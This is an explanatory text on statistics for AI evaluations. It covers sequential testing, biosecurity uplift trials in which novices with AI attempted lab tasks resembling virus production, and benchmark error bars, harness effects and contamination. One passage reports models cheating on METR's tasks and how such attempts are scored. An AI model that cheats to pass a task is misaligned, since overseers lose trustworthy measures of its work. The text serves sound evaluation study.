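The office researchers, with a p-value of 0.09, might be tempted to add 20 workers to each group and test again, then add 20 more if the result still isn't significant. Even if the model is useless, the p-value will rise and fall as data arrive, and each test is another chance for it to be below 0.05. With five equally spaced tests, the chance of a false positive is about 14% instead of 5%. With ten it is about 19%, and researchers who never stopped would be certain to get a significant result eventually. The temptation is stronger for AI developers, who can rerun a benchmark in an afternoon.

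Researchers can look at their data early if they plan for it. With an error-spending rule, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed in 1983, they set in advance how much of the 5% risk of a false positive they may have used by each stage of the study. One common version allows almost none of it at the start. With five equally spaced tests, the p-value must be below about 0.000001, 0.0008, 0.007, 0.022 and 0.042 in turn. The study can stop early if the effect is very large. Because the last threshold is close to the usual 0.05, the maximum sample needs to be only about 3% larger than in a study with a single test. The researchers can change the number of tests during the study, as long as they don't time them according to the results.

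E-values allow even more freedom. Suppose people compare answers from an old and a new model and pick the better answer. A researcher starts with an e-value of 1, multiplies it by 1.2 whenever the new model wins and by 0.8 whenever it loses, and claims that the new model is better if the e-value ever reaches 20. This is like starting with $1 and repeatedly betting a fifth of the money on the new model at even odds. If the models are equally good, each wins half the time, so the bets are fair and gamblers end with $1 on average. At most 1 gambler in 20 can therefore reach $20 and stop there, because otherwise the average would be above $1.

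The chance of a false positive is thus at most 5%, no matter how often the researcher looks or when the comparisons end. Each e-value here is a likelihood ratio that compares a 60% preference for the new model with no preference. If people really prefer the new model 60% of the time, the e-value takes about 150 comparisons on average to reach 20. Researchers can also multiply e-values from independent studies, even if someone started one study only because the previous one looked promising. But an e-value usually needs more data than a single test of a fixed sample with the same power.

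Neither method removes the exaggeration caused by stopping early, so a report of such a study should give an estimate and interval adjusted for the stopping rule.

### When a small study is worth running

Bacchetti (2010), in *Current Sample Size Conventions*, argues that no level of power separates adequate studies from inadequate ones, although many reviewers consider a medical study unsound if its power is below 80%. He also argues that a focus on power neglects a study's most important results, its estimates and confidence intervals. The office trial supports his argument, because the first 100 workers in each group reduce the standard error to 7 points and the next 100 reduce it only to 5. A small study can therefore be good value for its cost, as long as the researchers publish it whatever it finds, so that others can pool it with other studies.

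*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory asked ten employees without laboratory experience to insert a gene into harmless bacteria and make them produce a protein. Three of the five who had both OpenAI's o1 model and the internet completed all three days of work at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −16 to +73 percentage points. Even if AI raised the success rate from 20% to 60%, a trial of this size would have only about a 14% chance of producing a statistically significant result.

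The trial is almost worthless as a measurement of uplift, but the researchers learned a good deal by watching. In preparatory work, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The task was also too easy to reveal much difference, since most people could do most of it without AI, though the staff helped those who got stuck. Five participants are often enough to discover such problems. If a problem affects 30% of users, there is an 83% chance at least one of five will run into it.

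Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They recommend that researchers aim for "description over power", which is good advice for a pilot study. But variation between people is a reason to run a larger trial, and a government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know roughly how much it helps. Los Alamos's own researchers also want large trials, mainly to find out how AI helps, so that they can build cheaper tests from the results.

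A pilot can show whether the instructions are clear, how long the work takes and how many people drop out. Its estimate of the effect is too imprecise for planning the main trial, and if researchers run the main trial only because the pilot looked promising, that estimate is probably also too high. They should base the size of the main trial on the smallest effect of interest instead. If they can't run a trial that large, they can still run a smaller one, but they should say in advance that they will not treat a null result as reassurance.

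## What did the 2025 laboratory trial of AI help for novices show?

By early 2025, language models were answering questions about laboratory biology better than most experts. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. Scores like this made researchers and governments worry that a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. But a model that can describe an experiment may not be able to help a beginner complete it, because people learn much of laboratory work only by doing it.

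In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a randomised trial to measure how much the AI models of the time helped novices with laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It is the largest published trial of its kind, and its main result was null.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

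The researchers recruited 153 adults from the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Before being assigned to a group, everyone had four hours of training in using a language model.

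Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together these resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the researchers used only low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate. Participants received a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. The primary endpoint was success at all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production).

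Participants knew which group they were in because there was no way to disguise the chatbot. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from, because two couriers with no other part in the study collected the samples and mixed those from both groups together. Four people in the internet group admitted using AI occasionally, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

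The researchers preregistered the trial. They registered the detailed analysis plan while the trial was under way, but before they learned who was in which group. They also relaxed several criteria. On the second day, they lowered the micropipetting accuracy that participants needed to move on to other tasks. They lowered a threshold for molecular cloning before anyone had submitted a sample. After the trial had ended, they cut the threshold for virus production to a fifth of the original, because the limited materials they had supplied made the original too hard to reach. They still didn't know who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the new threshold to favour one side, but "success" was easier to achieve than under the preregistered criteria.

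### Four successes against five

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62 (P = 0.759). This p-value and the others for the trial's success rates are one-sided, so they measure evidence only for a benefit from AI. The trial's one-sided threshold of 0.05 is as lenient as a two-sided threshold of 0.10, which made it fairly easy for a benefit from AI to count as statistically significant.

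The trial was nevertheless badly underpowered. Hong and colleagues had used pilot simulations to plan for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have given them 90% power. Their assumption about cell culture was close for the internet group (53% expected, 55% observed). But far fewer of that group than expected succeeded at molecular cloning (58.5% expected, 18% observed) and virus production (42% expected, 12% observed).

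When so few people succeed, one or two lucky participants can reverse the result. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result, a success rate more than two and a half times as high. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. The odds ratio here is the odds of success in the AI group divided by the odds in the internet group, so a ratio of 2 would mean a success rate of about 12% with AI, compared with 6.6% without it. Although they made this calculation after the trial, they avoided the fallacy of observed power because they did not take the odds ratios of 2 and 3 from its results.

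The result is still some evidence against a large effect. With nine successes in total, a split of four with AI and five without is about 2.4 times as likely if AI makes no difference as it is if AI doubles the odds of success. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely would now put the probability of a doubling at about 30%.

### Percentage points or ratios?

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table compares some of the median forecasts with the researchers' own assumptions and the result.

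| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 | 2.15 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.25 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.33 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |
| 95% interval for the result | | | −9.9 to 6.9 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The interval excludes the planned difference of 21.6 percentage points and every other predicted difference in the table, but it includes all the predicted ratios. This is because so few people succeeded without AI. Doubling a success rate of 6.6% adds only 6.6 percentage points, whereas doubling a rate of 19% adds 19. The trial therefore refutes the claim that these models would enable another fifth of novices to complete the tasks, but leaves undecided whether they would double the number who can.

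The difference in percentage points shows how many more people per hundred would succeed under the trial's conditions. But the trial supplied the equipment and materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. A novice working alone elsewhere would probably succeed far less often than 6.6% of the time, so the difference in points wouldn't apply there. The ratio may not apply there either, but it is a more natural starting point for estimating the risk of an attack, and the trial's evidence about it is weak.

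Nobody seems to have decided before the trial how much uplift would be too much, and Hong and colleagues say there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift. The forecasters provide a rough guide. Parry and colleagues asked them how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%, and it would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it. The 2025 trial's interval excludes such a fivefold ratio, at least for novices using the models of that summer.

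The superforecasters' predictions were the closest to the actual success rates, and the virologists' were the furthest away. Parry and colleagues suggest that forecasting skill may have been more useful here than knowledge of virology, though they warn against concluding much from one result. The virologists' mistake was mostly that they overestimated the novices. They expected far too many people to succeed in both groups, but the ratio between their median predictions for the two groups was the smallest in the table and the closest to the trial's result.

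When 65 of the forecasters learned the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems right, given how few people succeeded in either group.

### How much weight do the other findings deserve?

With AI, more people succeeded at four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was significant when the researchers counted everyone.

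| Task | With AI | Without AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) | One-sided P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

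Cell culture is the best candidate for a real benefit. The researchers had named it in advance as one of four secondary endpoints, so they didn't pick it after seeing the main result. But they didn't correct for testing four endpoints, and a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0125 for significance.

Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture (P = 0.025). This analysis left out 13 people from the AI group and 12 from the internet group, and two of those left out of each group had succeeded. Dropping people after random assignment can bias a comparison, but there is little sign of that here because these numbers are similar. The P value doesn't meet the corrected threshold, and a two-sided test would give about 0.05.

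People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner (P = 0.02). This result partly reflects the same successes, so it adds less evidence than a separate experiment would. Hong and colleagues write that access to AI "did improve" performance in cell culture. It would be safer to say that it probably did, and that researchers should run another trial to check.

The researchers also divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate in 21 of them. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's summary, counts 16 out of 17 steps.) If the steps were independent and AI made no difference, a lead in at least 21 of them would happen by chance only about once in 180,000 trials. But nobody can complete a late step without the earlier ones, so a group that gets more people started will tend to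 stay ahead through the whole task. The 22 steps are therefore closer to four observations than to 22, and even those four are not independent, because the same people attempted all four tasks.

The results were less striking for the milestones that the researchers had preregistered, one for each of these four tasks. The AI group did better on three and very slightly worse on the fourth, and the lowest p-value was 0.084. A statistical model of how far people got in each task gave probabilities between 81% and 96% that AI helped them get further. This benefit is plausible because a chatbot can tell a beginner where to start. It would matter for safety if the people who got further could have finished with more than the eight weeks they had, but the trial didn't test this.

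In an exploratory analysis, the researchers tested whether AI helped some kinds of people more than others with cell culture. They found no significant differences by non-verbal reasoning, experience with biology or experience with language models. These results are only weak evidence that AI helped all groups equally. For experience with language models, the interval ranged from a much smaller benefit for experienced users to a slightly larger one.

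Non-verbal reasoning significantly predicted success in the internet group (P = 0.020) but not in the AI group (P = 0.075). This doesn't show that the association differed between the groups. The odds ratios were 1.95 in the internet group and 1.84 in the AI group, and they did not differ significantly (P = 0.90).

After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences between people. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this model from four candidates by how well each predicted data it hadn't used, and they report that the others gave similar overall estimates. This post hoc analysis deserves less trust than a planned one, but more than a striking subgroup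 result, because it uses every task instead of selecting the most favourable one.

Hong and colleagues say that the interval excludes effects above 2.6, but that limit applies to a single task and depends on their model. Benefits could compound across a project. If three tasks were independent and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.42, it would multiply the chance of succeeding at all three by about 2.9. The trial's tasks were not independent. If they had been, about 2% of the AI group and 1% of the internet group would have completed all three core tasks. The actual rates were higher, at 5.2% and 6.6%, presumably because the most able people succeeded at all three. For the core tasks, the model's estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

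An 85.5% probability isn't enough to announce that AI helps novices with laboratory work. But if missing a danger would be much worse than raising a false alarm, it is far too high for a government institute to be reassured by the trial.

### Why didn't AI help more?

Some people thought the null result confirmed that the need for hands-on skill protects the public, according to Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. Others thought the mid-2025 models were too weak.

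Some of the participants' reports support the emphasis on hands-on skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique instead of describing it in writing. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

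But the models also gave a lot of bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. This was a particular problem in molecular cloning, the only task in which fewer people succeeded with AI than without it.

Rodriguez and colleagues, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, looked more closely at that task in November 2026. They examined the step of choosing the right parts from a supplied set and the right method for combining them, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

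However, many of the 56 had requested extra parts along with the correct ones. According to their laboratory notebooks, 23 of the 56 used the wrong parts in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method, so many of the failures that had looked like clumsiness were mistakes in planning. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded at the bench, 12 (41%) did.

Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, and 31 of them ended up with the wrong parts or method. If better advice had led those 31 to the right choices, and they had then succeeded as often as the other 29, there would have been about 13 more successes. That would have raised the AI group's success rate in molecular cloning from 16% to 32%, compared with 18% in the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may have been more able in other ways.

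A more serious problem is that the reanalysis covered only the AI group. People in the internet group faced the same choice and completed the task about as often. Unless someone recodes the internet group's notebooks the same way, nobody can tell whether the models caused these mistakes or novices make them even without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues also chose this step because they expected models to help with it, so it may not be typical of the rest of the work.

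The participants may also have used the models badly. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to ask what had gone wrong. Luca Righetti, another senior author, writes in a post for METR that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models, and that other companies can take months to build useful tools on top of a new one. One piece of evidence against this explanation is that people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. But people chose how much to use it, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit. The interval for the effect of heavier use was also wide, with odds ratios from 0.71 to 2.73.

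The trial may also have studied the wrong people. An experienced biologist can recognise a bad answer and ask a better follow-up question, so a model might add more to that person's abilities than to a novice's. Righetti writes that the trial directly addressed only the danger of a novice using AI to do laboratory work, and that trials with teams of experts would be much harder to run. The participants were paid volunteers, half of them from biological fields, and they didn't have to obtain any materials. These differences from a real attacker make it hard to say whether the trial understates or overstates the danger.

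All of these explanations could be partly true, and the trial wasn't designed to separate them. To do that, researchers would have to vary the model, the training or the participants' experience, and assign each at random.

### Large uplift on a computer

By contrast, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) on biology problems done entirely on a computer. The novices worked on eight sets of problems and spent up to 13 hours on the longest. The researchers had results from experts using only the internet for four of the sets, and novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

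An interaction test comparing the two trials' ratios gives a p-value of about 0.01, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Weak models can't fully explain it either, because both trials used models from the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. People in a laboratory have to act on a model's answer rather than just copy it, as they can when answering a written question.

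The computer-based trial has the weaker design of the two. Ten people without a scientific background answered six of the eight problem sets, alternating between working with and without AI in a fixed order rather than a random one. The other two sets went to 47 people with scientific backgrounds, whom the researchers assigned at random. Some participants already had experience testing or prompting language models, and a few found some of the questions online.

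The ratio of 4.16 also sounds more impressive than the underlying scores. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, gives accuracies of about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so novices with AI still got most of the answers wrong. The published ratio presumably includes some adjustment, since these figures imply a ratio of about 3.4.

The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. Hindustan Times reports that on a widely used test of virology troubleshooting, experts scored 22% on average, novices with AI scored 28% and the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. The trial of diagnosis by the British public found the same pattern. Beginners fail to benefit from much of a model's ability when they have to ask the questions and judge the answers, even before any laboratory work begins.

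Some of the gap between test scores and practical results also comes from the tests. *LABBench2* (2026) replaced an older set of biology questions with more realistic tasks, for example by replacing multiple choice with open-ended answers, and the models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower. The gap can also change. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that leading models match or exceed experts at multi-step biology tasks that require software. In one demonstration, a model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully. If robots can do more of the work, a novice's lack of manual skill will be less of an obstacle.

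The Los Alamos pilot is one of the few other published studies of hands-on laboratory work, which Hong and colleagues describe as small or short. People with AI did better at the first attempt, which leans the opposite way from the 2025 trial's main result. The figures after a second attempt are unclear because Romero-Severson and colleagues say that three of the five people without AI had succeeded by then, but describe only two successes, one at each attempt. Four of the five people with AI succeeded within two attempts, so the difference is either 20 or 40 percentage points. With only ten participants, neither figure can support or contradict the larger trial.

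### What about newer models?

No published trial appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues say that these models no longer make several of the mistakes they found in the 2025 transcripts, and handle badly written prompts better. The 2025 result is therefore weaker evidence about the models people use now. But these improvements don't show that novices using the new models would succeed, because novices who received the right advice in 2025 still usually failed at the lab work.

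After their forecasters had learned the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues asked them what a repeat would find. The median prediction was that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, 7% is about five people. Active Site wants to repeat the trial, but a repeat of the same size and difficulty would tell researchers little unless the newer models helped a great deal. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate with an ordinary two-sided test. They would need fewer if the primary endpoint were a task that about half of the participants could complete without AI, such as cell culture, but success at one such task would be weaker evidence that someone could build a virus.

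## When does a higher test score show a more capable model?

Running a benchmark costs far less than running a laboratory trial, so developers publish scores for almost every new model. Anyone can count a model's correct answers, but people usually want to know how well it does a whole kind of work, and a benchmark contains only some of the questions that could represent that work. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary set, and the score as an estimate of how the model would do on all of them.

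If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has 164 problems, so a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The 95% interval for its score runs from about 42% to 58%.

### Noise from questions, answers and grading

This standard error combines two kinds of noise. Another equally suitable set of questions might have been easier. And because language models usually pick their words partly at random, their answers vary from run to run, as the coding agents' did. If a model answers each question K times, the variance of its average score is

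(V₁ + V₂/K)/n,

where V₁ is how much the model's chance of success varies between questions and V₂ is how much its answers to the same question vary. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which makes V₁ 1/12 and V₂ 1/6. Answering each question four times then halves the variance, but no amount of repetition can remove more than two-thirds of it.

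Miller advises against switching off the model's randomness instead, which would make it always give its most likely answer. On true-or-false questions with the same spread, the model would get the same half of the questions right every time. V₂ would fall to zero, but V₁ would rise to 1/4, which is the total for one random answer per question. The total would therefore be no lower, and repeating the questions would no longer reduce it.

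Some developers measure only the noise in a model's answers, by running it several times on the same questions. Wang (2025) explains in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this is enough only for people who care about exactly those questions, as learner drivers do when their theory test questions are public. The resulting confidence intervals are too narrow for any broader claim.

Confidence intervals are also too narrow when researchers treat related questions as independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. Miller used clustered standard errors, which account for how strongly scores vary together within each group of questions. For one of Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions were about as informative as 1,000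 independent ones. On a mathematics test that asks the same 250 problems in several languages, the standard error nearly doubled.

Grading adds a third kind of noise whenever answers need judgement. Developers often have another language model grade them, and some of these judges are stricter than others. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges rate 141 responses from four models for safety. Most responses were clearly safe, but the judges disagreed about the borderline ones. Differences between judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the average rating. In this test and another on political content, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the real uncertainty was two to three times as large.

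Adding questions doesn't solve this problem, because the same judge still scores every answer. In a simulation based on votes from Chatbot Arena, Messing found that ordinary 95% intervals from a single judge contained the right value only 78% of the time with 2,000 comparisons, and more often with 100. The extra comparisons narrowed the interval but left it centered on one judge's ratings. In the safety test, using three judges and three versions of the instructions halved the standard error but cost nine times as much.

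Messing's wider intervals describe how much a score might change with a different judge. When the same judge grades two models, its strictness affects both and largely cancels out of the difference between their scores. Kaplan relies on this cancellation to detect changes in a model's behaviour, but it fails if the judge prefers one model's style. He also recommends comparing two samples of answers from the same model. If they differ by as much as the old and new models do, the benchmark can't distinguish the models.

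### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose an old model scores 70% on 200 questions and a new one scores 75%. If the models had answered different sets of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference, calculated as in the office trial, would be 4.5 points. The 5-point gap would be only 1.1 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.26.

But both models answered the same questions, so the researchers can compare them question by question. Suppose that only the new model solved 15 of the questions, only the old one solved 5, and both had the same result on the other 180. Those 180 questions give no information about which model is better. If the models were equally good, each of the remaining 20 would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. Twenty coin tosses split 15 to 5 or more unevenly about 4% of the time, so p is about 0.04. This paired comparison is called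 McNemar's test, and here it gives stronger evidence than comparing only the total scores.

The result depends on how often the models disagree. If the new model alone had solved 40 questions and the old one alone 30, the gap would still be 5 points, but p would be 0.28. Clustering also matters. If the 200 questions were 40 problems, each asked in five languages, and each model either solved a problem in every language or failed it in every language, a lead of 15 questions to 5 would be a lead of 3 problems to 1, and p would be 0.63.

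Pairing works best when combined with repeated answers. With one answer per question and no pairing, a typical comparison on HumanEval needs a gap of 11 points to be significant. Wang calculates that pairing alone reduces this to 8 points, and that pairing combined with averaging over many answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, Wang compared two ways of training the same model. The paired difference was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, and 3.5 after averaging over five successive checkpoints.

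Readers often see only two published scores, so they can't do a paired test. Wang's rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, is that when each model answers each question once, the paired standard error of the difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For two models that solve around 80% of 500 tasks, that standard error is 1.8 points, so a lead of less than about 3.5 points isn't significant. For the example with 200 questions, the rule gives a standard error of 3.2 points, but the actual figure was 2.2 because the two models agreed unusually often.

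Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, based on a calculation that 969 would give 80% power to detect a 3-point difference between two models. The calculation uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference, but the correct value is 1/12, which lowers the number to about 730. More importantly, it assumes that the models' answers have no randomness. If the answers vary as much as in Miller's earlier example, the benchmark needs about 3,600 questions with one answer per question from each model, or about 1,000 with ten.

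### How many gaps on a leaderboard are real?

Leaderboards rank models by score, even when adjacent models score very close together. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents software for testing such gaps and applies it to nine models' scores, taken from a 2024 Meta report, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. After correcting for all 36 pairwise comparisons, Chandrahas found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant. These three gaps ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 points, and each had a corrected p-value of 0.065.

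The three gaps may still be real. Without the correction, each would have had a p-value between about 0.02 and 0.03. The correction makes sense for someone who wants to know whether the whole ranking is right, but a customer who planned from the start to compare only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o wouldn't need it. Chandrahas also had to use an unpaired test because the models' individual answers weren't public. A paired test might well have found a clear difference.

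Smaller benchmarks give less reliable rankings. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Its leaderboard publishes intervals based only on repeated runs, and these do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing recalculated the intervals to include uncertainty from the choice of tasks and harness, they overlapped for all 16 pairs. Exact ranks therefore mean little, though models far apart on the list may still differ clearly.

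### One model, several scores

Even a very precise score can mislead people about which part of a system improved. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar games whose rules they have to work out by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize got the lower score with its Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It got the higher score with the Provider Adapter harness, in which the model's earlier reasoning stays available from one request to the next and software condenses long sessions. The higher score also cost less to get, at $19,000 instead of $26,000.

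The choice of harness made more difference than how much the model reasoned. According to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning set to "none". Many people, including TNW in its launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's score in that same harness, which was 62.7%.

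OpenAI had some reason to object to the Standard harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026), published before Astra's release, explains that the company was puzzled by Sol's low scores. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels when it could keep its reasoning and condense long sessions. A customer who uses these settings every day will learn more from the higher score.

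Using the same harness for every model doesn't guarantee a fair test, because the harness may suit one model better than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues more generally that applying the same procedure to every system is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. Someone comparing the models themselves should look at scores from a common harness, while a customer choosing a product should compare each model in the best harness available to its customers, provided the testers put equal effort into each.

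Scoring rules can matter even more. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR published estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

Testers can count a cheating attempt as a failure, leave it out or count it as a success, and each choice gives a longer time horizon than the one before. Counting it as a failure suits an employer who wants the work done as requested, but may be too strict for someone worried about what the model could do, because a model that cheats on a task could sometimes have completed it honestly. Leaving out the attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. Counting them as successes at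 least partly measures how well the model gets past the scoring. METR was right to publish all three results, because they differ so much that a single figure with a confidence interval would hide most of the uncertainty.

### Leaked questions, wrong answers and perfect scores

A model may also have been trained on the benchmark's questions. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which can include the questions and their solutions. This is called contamination. Suppose a fifth of the questions in a benchmark have leaked, and a model gets all of those right but only 60% of the others. It will score 68%, which is 8 points too high. Contamination also distorts comparisons with an older model, because the new model's training data are more recent and more likely to include the leaked questions.

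One criterion in the rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* is whether researchers have tested for memorisation and similar explanations for a higher score. They can test for memorisation by writing new questions after the model's training has ended, or by rewording the old ones. If the new model's lead disappears on the new questions, the lead probably came from memorisation.

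Faulty answer keys cause a different error, because a model can lose marks for correct answers. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix faults in real software, and automated tests check the fixes. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. It also examined 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that fixed every fault correctly could therefore score as low as 84%, while one that remembered the expected code could score higher. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. A replacement needs the same scrutiny, and OpenAI has also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks.

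Tests written by experts can also contain errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath to address errors in 42% of the problems. Such errors matter most when scores are near the top of the scale. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that scores 95% may beat one that scores 93% only because it makes the same mistakes as the key.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer show much improvement. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the model reached the ceiling of FrontierMath's hardest tier with 98%. The corrected tier has 43 problems, so Astra missed one. Even a much more capable successor could solve only one more problem, so researchers would need harder problems to compare the two models.

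### What was tested, and what is claimed?

Even a benchmark with no leaks or errors supports only some of the claims people base on it. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) proposes that readers ask what someone is claiming, what the benchmark tested, and what evidence links the two. A claim may be about something researchers can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in an algebra textbook, or about an abstract ability they can only infer, such as reasoning.

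Salaudeen and colleagues use five kinds of validity to check whether a higher test score shows a more capable model. A test has content validity if it covers the relevant material, and criterion validity if its scores agree with an accepted standard or predict a later outcome. It has construct validity if it measures the intended ability and not something else, such as skill at taking tests. It has external validity if its results hold in other settings. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on those results.

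They apply these checks to GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a shorter version for policymakers, reports that experts with doctorates answer only 65% of GPQA's 448 questions correctly. The table summarises the researchers' verdicts on three claims people make when a model scores well.

| Claim | Further evidence it needs | Verdict |
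|---|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | A check that the questions cover the three subjects evenly | Mostly supported |
| It can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences | Results in other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and on open-ended questions | Needs more evidence |
| It has general reasoning abilities | Agreement with other tests of reasoning, and results outside science | Largely unsupported |

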